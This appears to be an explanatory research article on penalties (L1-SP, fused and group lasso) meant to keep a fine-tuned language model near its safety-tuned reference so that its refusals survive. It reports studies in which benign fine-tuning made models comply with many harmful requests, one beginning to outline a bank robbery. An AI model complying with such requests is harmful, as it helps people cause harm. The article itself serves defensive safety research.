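# Fused-lasso penalties for keeping a fine-tuned model close to a safety-tuned reference model

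## Why fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and the proposed remedy

Developers usually train a large language model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Companies and researchers then often fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data, which can weaken the refusals even when the new data has nothing to do with harm. One proposed remedy adapts the fused lasso, a statistical method that penalises differences between pairs of numbers. In fine-tuning, it would penalise any difference between a weight and its value in the safety-tuned model, in the hope that most weights will not change at all. Hardly anyone has tested this directly on language models, so support for it comes mostly from theorems about regression and experiments with related penalties.

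### Weights, losses and safety training

A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For language models the usual loss is −log P(answer | request), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves each weight a little that way, and repeats this with the next batch. Nothing in this procedure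 favours leaving a weight alone, so a weight moves even if the change helps only slightly on the new examples. The loss does not measure how the change affects anything else the weight was useful for.

Safety training uses the same procedure with different examples. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers teach the model to refuse unsafe queries, either by showing it good answers to imitate or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. The result is the reference model, the safety-tuned model from which fine-tuning starts. Some papers call this the "base model", though that phrase more often means a model before any safety training. Fine-tuning then runs the procedure again on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as medical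 questions or code.

### What harmless data does to refusals

To test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, researchers send it a fixed list of them before and after and count how many it answers. If each of K requests gets a score S of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else, the harmful-answer rate is (S₁ + … + S_K) / K. Assigning the scores is difficult. A crude method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts it as safe if it contains one. A second language model that is given both the request and the answer scores more accurately, but it can still be wrong.

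Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects refusals in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Two judge models sorted answers to 288 harmful requests into refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and only compliance counted as harmful. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with two of the requests (0.7%). After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of general instructions (the Alpaca and Dolly datasets) or coding instructions (Code-Alpaca), it complied with between 34% and 59%. After the same number of school mathematics or medical exam questions, it complied with between 0.3% and 1.4%. When asked how to rob a bank, the model refused both before fine-tuning and after the mathematics training, but after training on Alpaca it began to lay out a plan.

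The effect of fine-tuning depends on both the data and the model. Across eight chat models, 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions raised the rate by at least ten percentage points, and nearly all of those 84 were trained on instruction-style data. But the mathematics problems that left Llama's refusals unchanged raised the rate in another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Results also vary by chance, as three Alpaca runs on Llama that differed only in their random seed ended at 34%, 47% and 59%. Refusals weaken early in training. In a subset of runs that the researchers checked during training, those that ended with weakened refusals had already gained a median of 9 points after an eighth of the training, compared with 22 at the end.

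Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this effect in the models of 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. One pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1% and that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, the same researchers warned that customers may undo a model's safeguards by accident, just by using the provider's fine-tuning service.

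Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the rise in harmful answers to careless training settings. By changing settings such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), they reduced the harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning from about 16% to about 5%, with similar scores on a test of general usefulness. They scored refusals by keywords, so the absolute rates should be treated with some caution. Still, the improvement means that a penalty has to outperform well-chosen settings, because default settings are too weak a baseline.

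### Why a harmful-answer rate needs a capability score beside it

A rate on its own can mislead in both directions, and Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how. They fine-tuned four small chat models on tasks with checkable answers and recorded task accuracy next to the share of 1,840 safety questions whose answers a judge model, Llama Guard, flagged as harmful. Here are four of their cases, each at the checkpoint with the best accuracy:

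| Model and task | Accuracy, before → after | Harmful-answer rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama-8B, science questions with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen-4B, true-or-false reading questions | 87.2% → 90.1% | 27.0% → 5.2% |

The alarming result in the multiple-choice row overstates the loss of safety. When the researchers read the outputs of models trained on that task, many of the replies to safety questions were a single letter, because the models had learned to answer in that format. The judge flagged many of these letters as unsafe. A model that answers "C" to a request for help with a crime has lost the ability to hold a conversation, but it has not helped anyone commit the crime.

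The choice of test questions can also change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. After mathematics training, Llama-8B scored as safer than the reference model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

A penalty that holds a model near its starting point can be set so high that no weight changes. The harmful-answer rate then stays the same, but the model learns nothing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with SafeLoRA, an existing method that edits the weights after fine-tuning to protect safety. On Llama-8B and school mathematics, its safest version cut the harmful-answer rate to 2.5% but scored only 49.7% on the task, barely above the 45.9% scored before fine-tuning. Another version kept 67.8% accuracy with a harmful-answer rate of 3.2%. Choosing by safety alone would have selected the version that had mostly undone the training.

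These objections seem to qualify the result of Cao and colleagues without overturning it. Their judges had a separate label for incoherent text, so stray letters cannot explain a rise to 59%. But Cao and colleagues report no task scores, so it is unclear how much usefulness the model gained in exchange for the lost refusals. Their runs were also short. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness tended to rise in the first pass or two through the data and fall again later, so a run of 1,600 examples may end when the model is near its most harmful.

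### How far the weights have moved

The remedy needs a way to say how far a fine-tuned model is from its reference model. Subtract the old weights from the new ones, one by one, and the result is the weight difference, δ. Take a toy model with four weights:

- reference model: (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 2.0)
- fine-tuned model: (0.5, −1.2, 0.7, 1.7)
- weight difference δ: (0, 0, 0.4, −0.3)

Two of the four entries are exactly zero. When most entries are zero, the difference is sparse.

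There are two common ways to turn δ into a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a different fine-tuning run had moved all four weights by 0.25. Its L2 norm would also be 0.5, but its L1 norm would be 1.0. The L1 norm is lower for the first run, which concentrated its change in fewer weights. This suggests why someone who wants most weights left alone would penalise the L1 norm.

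Much fine-tuning in practice uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts δ in another way. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and only the thin ones train. In the smallest case these are a single column and a single row. The column (1, 2, 3) times the row (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) gives a three-by-three table of changes:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
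| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Six trained numbers determine nine changes. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and sixteen such column-row pairs (rank 16), LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training all the weights gives a much less regular δ. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, in experiments on safety training for reasoning models, the differences from full fine-tuning had high rank in most layers, so a small number of column-row pairs cannot closely reproduce them.

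LoRA represents its change to the weights with few trained numbers, but within the matrices it modifies, that change is usually not sparse. All nine entries in the small table, for example, are nonzero.

### The remedy, and the three links it needs

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune on the new task as usual, but add to the loss a constant times the L1 norm of the difference between the fine-tuned and safety-tuned weights. A weight then moves away from its safety-tuned value only if the move lowers the new task's loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

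Chen and colleagues analyse a close relative. In their version the fine-tuned weights must stay within a fixed distance of the reference model, on the premise that a nearby model will be about as safe. The L1 version replaces "nearby" with something closer to "mostly identical". To get from there to preserved refusals, three things have to hold:

1. The penalty leaves only a few weights changed.
2. A model with few changed weights behaves much as it did before.
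3. The behaviour that stays the same includes the refusals.

People tend to confuse these claims, but each can fail while the others hold. Whether the penalty produces exact zeros is a question about optimisation. Regression theory covers this question in depth, but the setting of its theorems is very different from a network with billions of weights trained in small, noisy steps.

Changing only a few weights can still change a model's behaviour substantially, because the effect also depends on how large the changes are and how sensitive the output is to them. Chen and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuned model lies within distance ε of the reference model, its loss on the original safety examples exceeds the reference model's by at most L × ε, where L is a constant for how steeply that loss can change nearby. This bound depends on the distance between the models, not on the number of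 changed weights. If ε = 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.2 when L = 2, which is reassuring, but by as much as 20 when L = 200, which makes the guarantee useless. The theorem assumes that some such L exists but does not give its size.

A small overall change in a model's behaviour is neither enough to preserve its refusals nor necessary for preserving them. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a model could lose every refusal, treat the other ninety-nine requests exactly as before, and hardly change by any overall measure. Llama-8B, by contrast, gained 26 points on science questions, a large change in behaviour, while its harmful-answer rate fell slightly. Whether refusals survive depends a lot on whether fine-tuning on the new task changes weights that the refusals depend on, and on whether safety behaviour is concentrated in a few places or spread through the network.

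The LoRA recipe used by Cao and colleagues altered only the attention matrices, which pass information between positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B these hold roughly a sixth of the weights (an estimate from the model's dimensions, not a figure from the paper). About five sixths of the weights therefore did not change at all, yet the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7% to as much as 59%. Leaving most of the weights alone is therefore not enough by itself to preserve safety. This is not a fair test of the L1 penalty, however, because the recipe fixed in advance which weights could move, and presumably nearly all the weights inside the attention matrices did. With an L1 penalty, which weights move would depend on how much each one helps the new task, and far fewer might change.

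## The penalty and which weights it leaves unchanged

The remedy comes from regression, where a model predicts a number y by multiplying each measured feature by a coefficient β_j and adding up the results. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, and it almost always gives every feature a nonzero coefficient, useful or not. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, also charges for the size of the coefficients. It minimises

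½ Σ (y_i − prediction_i)² + λ Σ |β_j|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, more and more coefficients become exactly zero.

### Fusing neighbours

The lasso ignores the order of the features, but in some data the order matters. In protein mass spectroscopy, for example, each feature is the signal at one point along a scale of masses, and neighbouring points tend to carry similar information. For such data Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005), in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, proposed a penalty with two terms:

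λ₁ Σ |β_j| + λ₂ Σ |β_j − β_(j−1)|

The second term penalizes the size of each jump between neighbouring coefficients. The coefficients (0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 4, 3, 0) both have absolute values that sum to 9, but the jumps in the first sum to 6 and those in the second to 8. Just as the lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, the second term sets many jumps to exactly zero, so neighbouring coefficients fuse into runs of equal values. This helps most when there are far more features than samples, because the data then cannot determine each coefficient separately but may be enough to determine a few shared values.

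The pairs can be the edges of any graph the user chooses, not only neighbours on a line. *The Solution Path of the Generalized Lasso* (Tibshirani and Taylor, 2011) covers this case, with a penalty on the difference across each edge. In one of its examples, the nodes are the 48 mainland US states, edges join states that share a border, and the data are H1N1 flu rates from 2009. The penalty merges many of the states into regions with a common rate.

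### Pairing each weight with its old value

For fine-tuning, draw a graph with two nodes for each weight: its new value w_j and its value in the reference model, w⁰_j. Join each new value to its old one and to nothing else. The fusion term is then

λ Σ |w_j − w⁰_j| = λ Σ |δ_j|

Each edge connects a trainable weight to its constant reference value rather than to another trainable weight, so the penalty reduces to an ordinary lasso on the weight difference δ. "Fusing" a weight here means leaving it at its reference value.

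Takada and Fujisawa (2020) point out the same reduction for regression in *Transfer Learning via ℓ1 Regularization*. When the penalty contains only the difference term, their method amounts to fitting a lasso to the old model's errors on the new data. In work on neural networks, the penalty is called L1-SP, a name from Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), who tested it on image classifiers in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They describe it as intermediate between L2-SP, which penalises the squared distance from the starting point, and freezing part of the network by hand.

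The reduction simplifies the theory because results about the lasso apply directly to δ. Tibshirani and Taylor show that no such change of variables exists for a fused lasso whose graph has more edges than nodes.

### Where real fusion remains

The penalty becomes a true fusion penalty again when the weights at both ends of an edge can change during training. For example, a company that fine-tunes the same reference model for several customers, and expects the resulting models to have much in common, could penalise the differences between those models as well as their distance from the reference.

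Danaher, Wang and Witten (2011), in *The joint graphical lasso for inverse covariance estimation across multiple classes*, apply a similar penalty to networks of related genes, one for cancerous tissue and one for normal tissue. For two models, they give an exact rule for each pair of matching entries. If the values the two datasets favour differ by more than 2λ, each moves towards the other by λ. Otherwise both become the average. With λ = 0.2, favoured values of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.7 and 0.5, while 0.5 and 0.3 both become 0.4. Neither dataset favoured the merged value, which may be far from the reference model's value. A safety-tuned reference has to stay fixed, or the fine-tuning data would change it too.

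With many models, the penalty can fuse whole matrices, rows or single entries. In *Row-wise Fusion Regularization*, Zhou, Li and Zheng (2025) use a penalty that fuses coefficient matrices row by row, where each client fits its own matrix without sharing its data. They argue that fusing whole matrices forces together clients who agree about some variables but not others, and that fusing single entries ignores how the entries in a row belong together.

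The penalty could also tie changes across the layers of a single model by penalising the difference between δ for a weight in one layer and δ for the matching weight in the next. *Extending Occam's inversion with lasso fusion, overcomplete dictionaries, and isotropic total variation* (2026), which uses the fused lasso to recover hidden profiles from indirect measurements, explains that applying fusion to the shift from an uneven reference preserves the differences already in the reference. The layers could therefore stay as unlike each other as they were in the reference model. But if every layer shifted by the same amount, this term would be zero, so it would not keep the model near the reference without a penalty on δ itself. It is also hard to see why the weight in row 17, column 40 of one layer should be closely related to the weight in the same position in the next.

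### Dropping the pull towards zero

The 2005 fused lasso also pulls the coefficients themselves towards zero. This makes sense in regression, where a zero coefficient means that a feature does not matter and analysts often suspect that most features do not. But nearly every weight in a pretrained network is nonzero and was learned in training. Pulling these weights towards zero undoes some of that training, even where the change does not help with the new task.

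Takada and Fujisawa keep both terms, and their theorem on when an estimate stays unchanged shows how the two terms conflict. The strength of the pull towards zero is λ₁, and that of the pull towards the old value is λ₂. A positive coefficient keeps its old value only if the new data push it upwards with a force between λ₁ − λ₂ and λ₁ + λ₂. If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, the coefficient moves even when the new data do not push on it.

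Weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights, causes a similar problem, and many training recipes include it by default. At a strength of 0.1, it pulls a weight of 2.0 towards zero with a force of 0.2, the most that an L1-SP penalty with λ = 0.2 can resist. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that weight decay is L2-SP with a reference of zero.

That difference has a large effect in practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a scene-recognition network on indoor scenes, then put back its original final layer to measure how well it still did the first task. It had lost 24.1 percentage points of accuracy with ordinary weight decay, but only 5.3 with L2-SP. For a network trained on general objects and fine-tuned on dog breeds, the losses were 14.1 and 4.7 points. These experiments measured the accuracy of image classifiers, not whether a model keeps its refusals,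 but they are still a good reason to drop the pull towards zero. Li and colleagues kept it only for the new final layer, which had no earlier values to be pulled towards.

### When a weight stays put

Take one weight at its reference value and hold all the others fixed. Let g be the slope of the task loss with respect to that weight, its gradient. If the weight rises by a tiny amount t, the task loss changes by g·t and the penalty grows by λ·t, so the total changes by (λ + g)·t. If the weight falls by t, the total changes by (λ − g)·t. Neither move lowers the total as long as

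|g| ≤ λ

This is the condition for a weight to remain unchanged. *Grafting* (Perkins, Lacker and Theiler, 2003) uses the same argument for weights that start at zero, and applies it to both linear models and small neural networks. The argument requires only that the model's output vary smoothly with its weights. It carries over to fine-tuning if each weight is measured from its reference value.

Under L2-SP, by contrast, any nonzero gradient moves the weight, because the penalty (c/2)·δ² has zero slope at δ = 0.

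The condition applies to the gradient at the end of training, so a weight with a small gradient at the start can still move later if changes to other weights increase its gradient. For a neural network, whose loss can have many valleys, the condition rules out small improvements nearby but not a better solution far away. In regression, the loss has a single valley, and Takada and Fujisawa prove that, with only the difference term, the old model stays completely unchanged if and only if every coefficient's gradient there is at most λ. The largest gradient at the reference model is therefore a useful upper limit for λ. Above that limit, small steps away from the reference cannot lower the total of loss and penalty, and training may well teach the model nothing.

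To find out how far a weight moves, suppose the task loss is a simple bowl, ½(δ − a)², where a is the change that would suit the task best. Adding λ|δ| leaves three cases:

- If δ is positive, the slope of the total is δ − a + λ, which is zero at δ = a − λ. This solution is really positive only if a > λ.
- If δ is negative, the same reasoning gives δ = a + λ, which requires a < −λ.
- If a lies between −λ and λ, neither solution is valid and the minimum is at δ = 0.

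This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves a towards zero by λ and stops at zero if a would cross it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it after each training step to get exact zeros, because adding the L1 term to the loss leaves values only close to zero.

The bowl above has a curvature of 1. With curvature h, the loss is (h/2)(δ − a)², the gradient at the reference value has size h·a, and the threshold for a becomes λ/h. With λ = 0.2, a weight that would ideally move by 0.1 in a steep bowl (h = 10) has a gradient of 1 and moves by 0.08. A weight that would ideally move by 1 in a shallow bowl (h = 0.1) has a gradient of 0.1 and stays where it is. Whether a weight moves depends on how much the task loss would improve per unit of movement.

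The condition for leaving a weight unchanged uses the gradient from the new task's examples and ignores whether refusals depend on that weight. If one weight is essential for refusing and another is irrelevant to it, but the new data produce equally large gradients for both, L1-SP treats them the same way.

A weight that has an effect only when the request is harmful will have almost no gradient on harmless examples, so L1-SP will safely keep it exactly at its reference value. A weight that helps determine whether the model answers or refuses is more worrying. Every example in a general instruction dataset rewards answering, so training on such data may push hard on that weight, and it could be among the first to move. This might partly explain why instruction data weakened Llama's refusals in the experiments of Cao and colleagues while school mathematics did not, but that is a conjecture.

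### An example with four weights

Suppose the task loss is quadratic in each weight separately, with a curvature of 1, and is lowest when four weights change by (0.9, 0.3, −0.1, 0.05). L1-SP soft-thresholds these changes at λ = 0.2, giving (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0). L2-SP divides every change by 1 + c. Setting c ≈ 0.467 makes the comparison fair, because both penalties then reduce the task loss from 0.456 to 0.046, about 90% of the possible improvement.

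| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | L1 norm of δ | L2 norm of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| L1-SP | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| L2-SP | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

L1-SP changes two weights instead of four, but it ends up further from the reference model in straight-line (L2) distance. Of all the changes that reach a given task loss, L2-SP finds the one with the smallest L2 norm and L1-SP finds the one with the smallest L1 norm, so neither can do better than the other on the norm the other minimizes. A guarantee based on L2 distance would favour L2-SP here.

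L2-SP is the better choice if the refusals depend on the first weight, which moves by 0.61 under L2-SP and 0.70 under L1-SP. L2-SP limits the largest changes more because its pull grows as a weight moves away from its reference value, while the pull of L1-SP is the same at every distance. If the refusals depend on the last two weights, L1-SP is better, since it leaves them unchanged.

Choosing the wrong penalty may do much more harm in one case than in the other. Suppose the harm to safety grows with the square of the change, as it would for a smooth safety loss that starts at its minimum, and that all four weights are equally sensitive. If safety depends on the first weight, choosing L1-SP over L2-SP adds about 0.114 to the sum of squared changes in the weights that affect safety. If it depends on the last two, choosing L2-SP over L1-SP adds about 0.006, roughly a twentieth as much. On these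 assumptions, exact zeros help much only if the weights with small changes are unusually sensitive, or if there are so many of them that their effects add up. The second condition is a serious possibility, because a network with billions of weights could well have a very large number of small changes.

### The L1 norm depends on the coordinates

Perkins and colleagues note that rotating the axes leaves the solution under a squared penalty the same but usually alters the solution under an L1 penalty. Suppose two weights each change by 0.5, so the change has an L1 norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 0.71. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one of them points along the change, its coordinates become (0.71, 0). The L2 norm is still 0.71, but the L1 norm has dropped to 0.71, and the change, which was spread over both coordinates, is now sparse.

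In a language model some of these axes are arbitrary. Each layer of a transformer, the standard language model design, reads from a vector called the residual stream and adds its result back to it. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate this vector throughout the network without changing what the network computes. If Q is the rotation, a layer that used to compute W_in·x now receives Qx and uses the matrix W_in·Qᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity, the layer computes the same numbers as before. The matrix that writes the result back gets an extra factor of Q, which puts the result into the rotated coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this fails for networks with LayerNorm, a rescaling step that subtracts the mean and so treats one direction differently from the rest. It works with the simpler RMSNorm that Llama models use, once its learned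 scales have been moved into the neighbouring matrices.

There are infinitely many versions of Llama, related by rotations, that have different weights and identical outputs. Fine-tuning two of these versions on the same data with L1-SP would generally produce models that behave differently, because a weight that stays fixed in one version corresponds to a mixture of weights in the other. With L2-SP, exact minimisation would give equivalent models, because rotations leave the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged, a fact that *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses to compress models. The axes of the released model could still be special if training tends to line up useful features with them. But whether "95% of the weights did not change" depends partly on the coordinates in which the developer stored the model.

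### Penalising LoRA's factors is a different penalty

LoRA raises the same issue more sharply. A training program would naturally penalise the two thin matrices, B and A, rather than their product BA, which is the weight difference. But many pairs of factors give the same product. The column (1, 2, 3) times the row (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) gives the same nine weight changes as (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) times (1, 2, 1). The absolute values of the factors sum to 6.4 in the first pair and 4.6 in the second, while the L1 norm of δ is 2.4 in both cases. *GPart* (2026) makes the general point that a quantity that changes when the factors change but their product does not is a property of the representation, not of the fine-tuned model.

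Zeros in the factors do not produce many zeros in δ either. At rank 16, each entry of δ is a sum of sixteen products of factor entries. If an L1 penalty on the factors set a random half of their entries to zero, each product would be nonzero with probability ¼, and the chance that all sixteen are zero would be 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. About 99% of the weights in the matrix would therefore still change.

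A squared penalty on the LoRA factors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product, a known result that *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty to whole weight matrices and shows that each step subtracts a fixed amount from the singular values. This resembles soft-thresholding, but it removes directions instead of individual weights, so the result has low rank but need not be sparse. Sparsity penalties inside LoRA can also lower rank, and *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide how much rank each matrix gets.

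Ordinary weight decay on LoRA's factors is already a kind of closeness penalty, since shrinking their product BA brings the model back towards its reference. But it does not keep most weights fixed. To do that, the penalty has to act on every entry of BA, which requires computing the full-sized product and gives up part of LoRA's saving.

### Freezing whole neurons

A single weight is a rather small unit to preserve. If a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and 4,000 of them stay fixed, the other 96 can still change what it responds to. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a group lasso on δ, which puts the weights into groups and penalises

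λ Σ_g √p_g · ‖δ_g‖₂

where δ_g is the part of δ in group g, p_g is the number of weights in that group, and ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm. In their image networks a group held all the incoming weights of one channel, a detector that the network applies across the whole image. The natural counterpart in a language model is the set of weights coming into one neuron.

The L2 norm inside the sum is not squared, so it has a sharp point at zero, as the absolute value does, and a group can stay exactly at its reference values. A group stays there when the L2 norm of its gradients is at most λ√p_g, or equivalently when their root-mean-square is at most λ. Otherwise, in the simple bowl, every change in the group shrinks by the same factor. For a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights, the threshold on the L2 norm is 64λ. If one weight has a gradient of 20λ and the rest have none, the group penalty holds the whole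 neuron fixed, while L1-SP would let that one weight move.

The choice of groups affects which weights move, because a weight under little pressure stays fixed only if the rest of its group is under little pressure too. In the four-weight example at λ = 0.2, grouping the first two weights together and the last two together gives about (0.63, 0.21, 0, 0), so the second group stays frozen. Grouping the first weight with the third and the second with the fourth gives about (0.62, 0.02, −0.07, 0.004), so all four weights move.

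Grouping by neuron also removes the dependence on the residual stream's coordinates. A rotation of the stream mixes a neuron's incoming weights with one another but not with those of other neurons, and it leaves each group's L2 norm unchanged. Unlike the stream's coordinates, the neurons are not arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately and a rotation that mixed them would change the output. Finding that a neuron's incoming weights did not change is therefore more robust than finding that a single weight did not change. A frozen neuron still computes the same function of its inputs, but those inputs can shift if fine-tuning has changed any earlier layer.

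## What is proved about sparse differences in regression

The theorems about penalties like L1-SP mostly concern linear regression. They show how much it helps to stay close to an old model that is nearly right for a new task, which also matters for fine-tuning. The benefit depends mainly on the distance between the old model and the best model for the new task. That distance is easy to define in regression but much harder in a network.

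### Transfer Lasso

Takada and Fujisawa call their method Transfer Lasso. It starts from a source estimate β⁰, a set of coefficients from earlier data, and minimises

(1/2n) Σ (y_i − prediction_i)² + λ(α‖β‖₁ + (1 − α)‖β − β⁰‖₁)

over n new observations. The total strength of the penalty is λ, and α divides it between a pull towards zero and a pull towards the source. At α = 1 this is the ordinary lasso, which ignores the source, and at α = 0 it is L1-SP.

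Suppose the new data come from a linear model with true coefficients β*, of which s are nonzero, plus random noise. Let δ* = β* − β⁰ be the true difference, so that ‖δ*‖₁ is the source's total error. Takada and Fujisawa prove that, with high probability, the estimate β̂ satisfies

‖β̂ − β*‖₂² ≤ (a²λ²s/φ²) · (1 + √(1 + 2(1 − α)φ‖δ*‖₁ / (a²λs)))²

Here a = α + c for a constant c > 0, and φ measures how well the data can distinguish between different sets of coefficients. As λ shrinks, the right-hand side is of the order of

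a²λ²s + (1 − α)λ‖δ*‖₁

The term with s is the error from learning from noisy data, and the term with ‖δ*‖₁ is the error from starting from a wrong source. The penalty weight λ has to exceed the largest chance correlation between the noise and any of the p features, which is of the order of √(log p/n).

If the source is exactly right, only the noise term of the bound remains. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the bound is then at most a quarter of the ordinary lasso's.

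Soft-thresholding shows how errors in the source carry over to the estimate. With α = 0, no noise and a loss with curvature 1 in each coefficient, coefficient j is wrong by |δ*_j| or λ, whichever is smaller. Its squared error is at most λ|δ*_j|, so the total is at most λ‖δ*‖₁. The total also depends on how the source's error is spread, because L1-SP corrects a few large errors well but many small ones badly. For example, a source that is wrong by 0.1 in each of fifty coefficients has the same L1 error as one that is wrong by 5 in a single coefficient. At λ = 0.2, the fifty small errors are unchanged and their squares total 0.5, while the single large error shrinks to 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04.

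With α = 0 the true coefficients themselves need not be sparse. L1-SP is a lasso on the difference, so the usual lasso bound applies with s replaced by k, the number of coefficients that the source gets wrong:

‖β̂ − β*‖₂² ≤ 4(1 + c)²λ²k/φ²

This matters for networks, where nearly every weight is nonzero and a bound that grows with s would be useless.

The penalty pulls each coefficient towards zero with strength λα and towards its source value with strength λ(1 − α), and these pulls conflict wherever the source value is nonzero. At α = 0.75 and λ = 0.4 the strengths are 0.3 and 0.1, so a coefficient with a positive source value keeps that value only if the new data push it upwards with a force between 0.2 and 0.4. Where the source value is zero, both pulls hold the coefficient at zero, and it moves only if the force exceeds λ.

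### How it did in simulations

Takada and Fujisawa tested Transfer Lasso on a sudden change by generating ten datasets in sequence, each with 50 observations of 100 features. Ten features had nonzero coefficients, drawn at random between −1 and 1. After the fifth dataset, five of those coefficients dropped to zero and five others became nonzero. Transfer Lasso used each dataset's estimate as the source for the next. Averaged over 100 repetitions, it was more accurate at every step than a lasso fitted to the current dataset alone. A lasso fitted to all the data so far was the most accurate method before the change but had large errors after it.

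The old and new true coefficients differ in ten places, and ten of the new coefficients are nonzero. The difference and the new coefficients both have an expected L1 norm of 5, so in expected L1 distance even a perfect estimate of the old coefficients is no closer to the new ones than a vector of zeros. Transfer Lasso was partly protected because cross-validation (testing each setting on held-out data) chose α from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and α = 1 ignores the source. L1-SP fixes α at 0, so it can reduce the source's influence only by weakening the whole penalty.

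Another simulation used 500 source observations and 50 new ones, and each active feature was replaced by another with a probability that varied between 0 and 1. Transfer Lasso had the lowest error at almost all probabilities. Pooling the two datasets was better when no features were replaced, and ignoring the source data was slightly better when most of the active features were.

### Trans-Lasso and sparse contrasts

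Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, assume access to the source data and not just the source estimate. Their method, Trans-Lasso, has two steps:

1. Fit a lasso to the source and target data together, which gives coefficients ŵ.
2. Fit another lasso, on the target data alone, to the errors that ŵ leaves. Add the resulting correction δ̂ to ŵ.

Step 2 is L1-SP with ŵ as the reference. Step 1 has no counterpart in most fine-tuning, because a company that downloads a safety-tuned model rarely has its training data.

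The method relies on the sparse-contrast assumption, which says that the difference between the target's true coefficients and each useful source's is small in a particular sense. It can mean that at most h coefficients differ, or that the differences have an L1 norm of at most h. Under the L1 version, with n₀ target observations and n_A from useful sources, the squared error is of the order of

s·log p/(n_A + n₀) + min(s·log p/n₀, h√(log p/n₀), h²)

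The ordinary lasso on the target data has an error of order s·log p/n₀. Li, Cai and Li also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can achieve a better rate across all problems that satisfy the assumption.

The simulations had 500 features, 16 of them active, with 150 target observations and twenty sources of 100 observations each. Putting these numbers into the formulas, without the unknown constants, gives 0.66 for the ordinary lasso, which ignores the sources. If all twenty sources are useful and each differs from the target by 0.3 in two coefficients, then h = 0.6 and the formula gives 0.17. If each differs by 0.3 in twelve coefficients, then h = 3.6 and the formula gives 0.71, so the guarantee is no better than the ordinary lasso's. More source data reduce only the error in what the tasks share, because the correction still has to be estimated from the target data.

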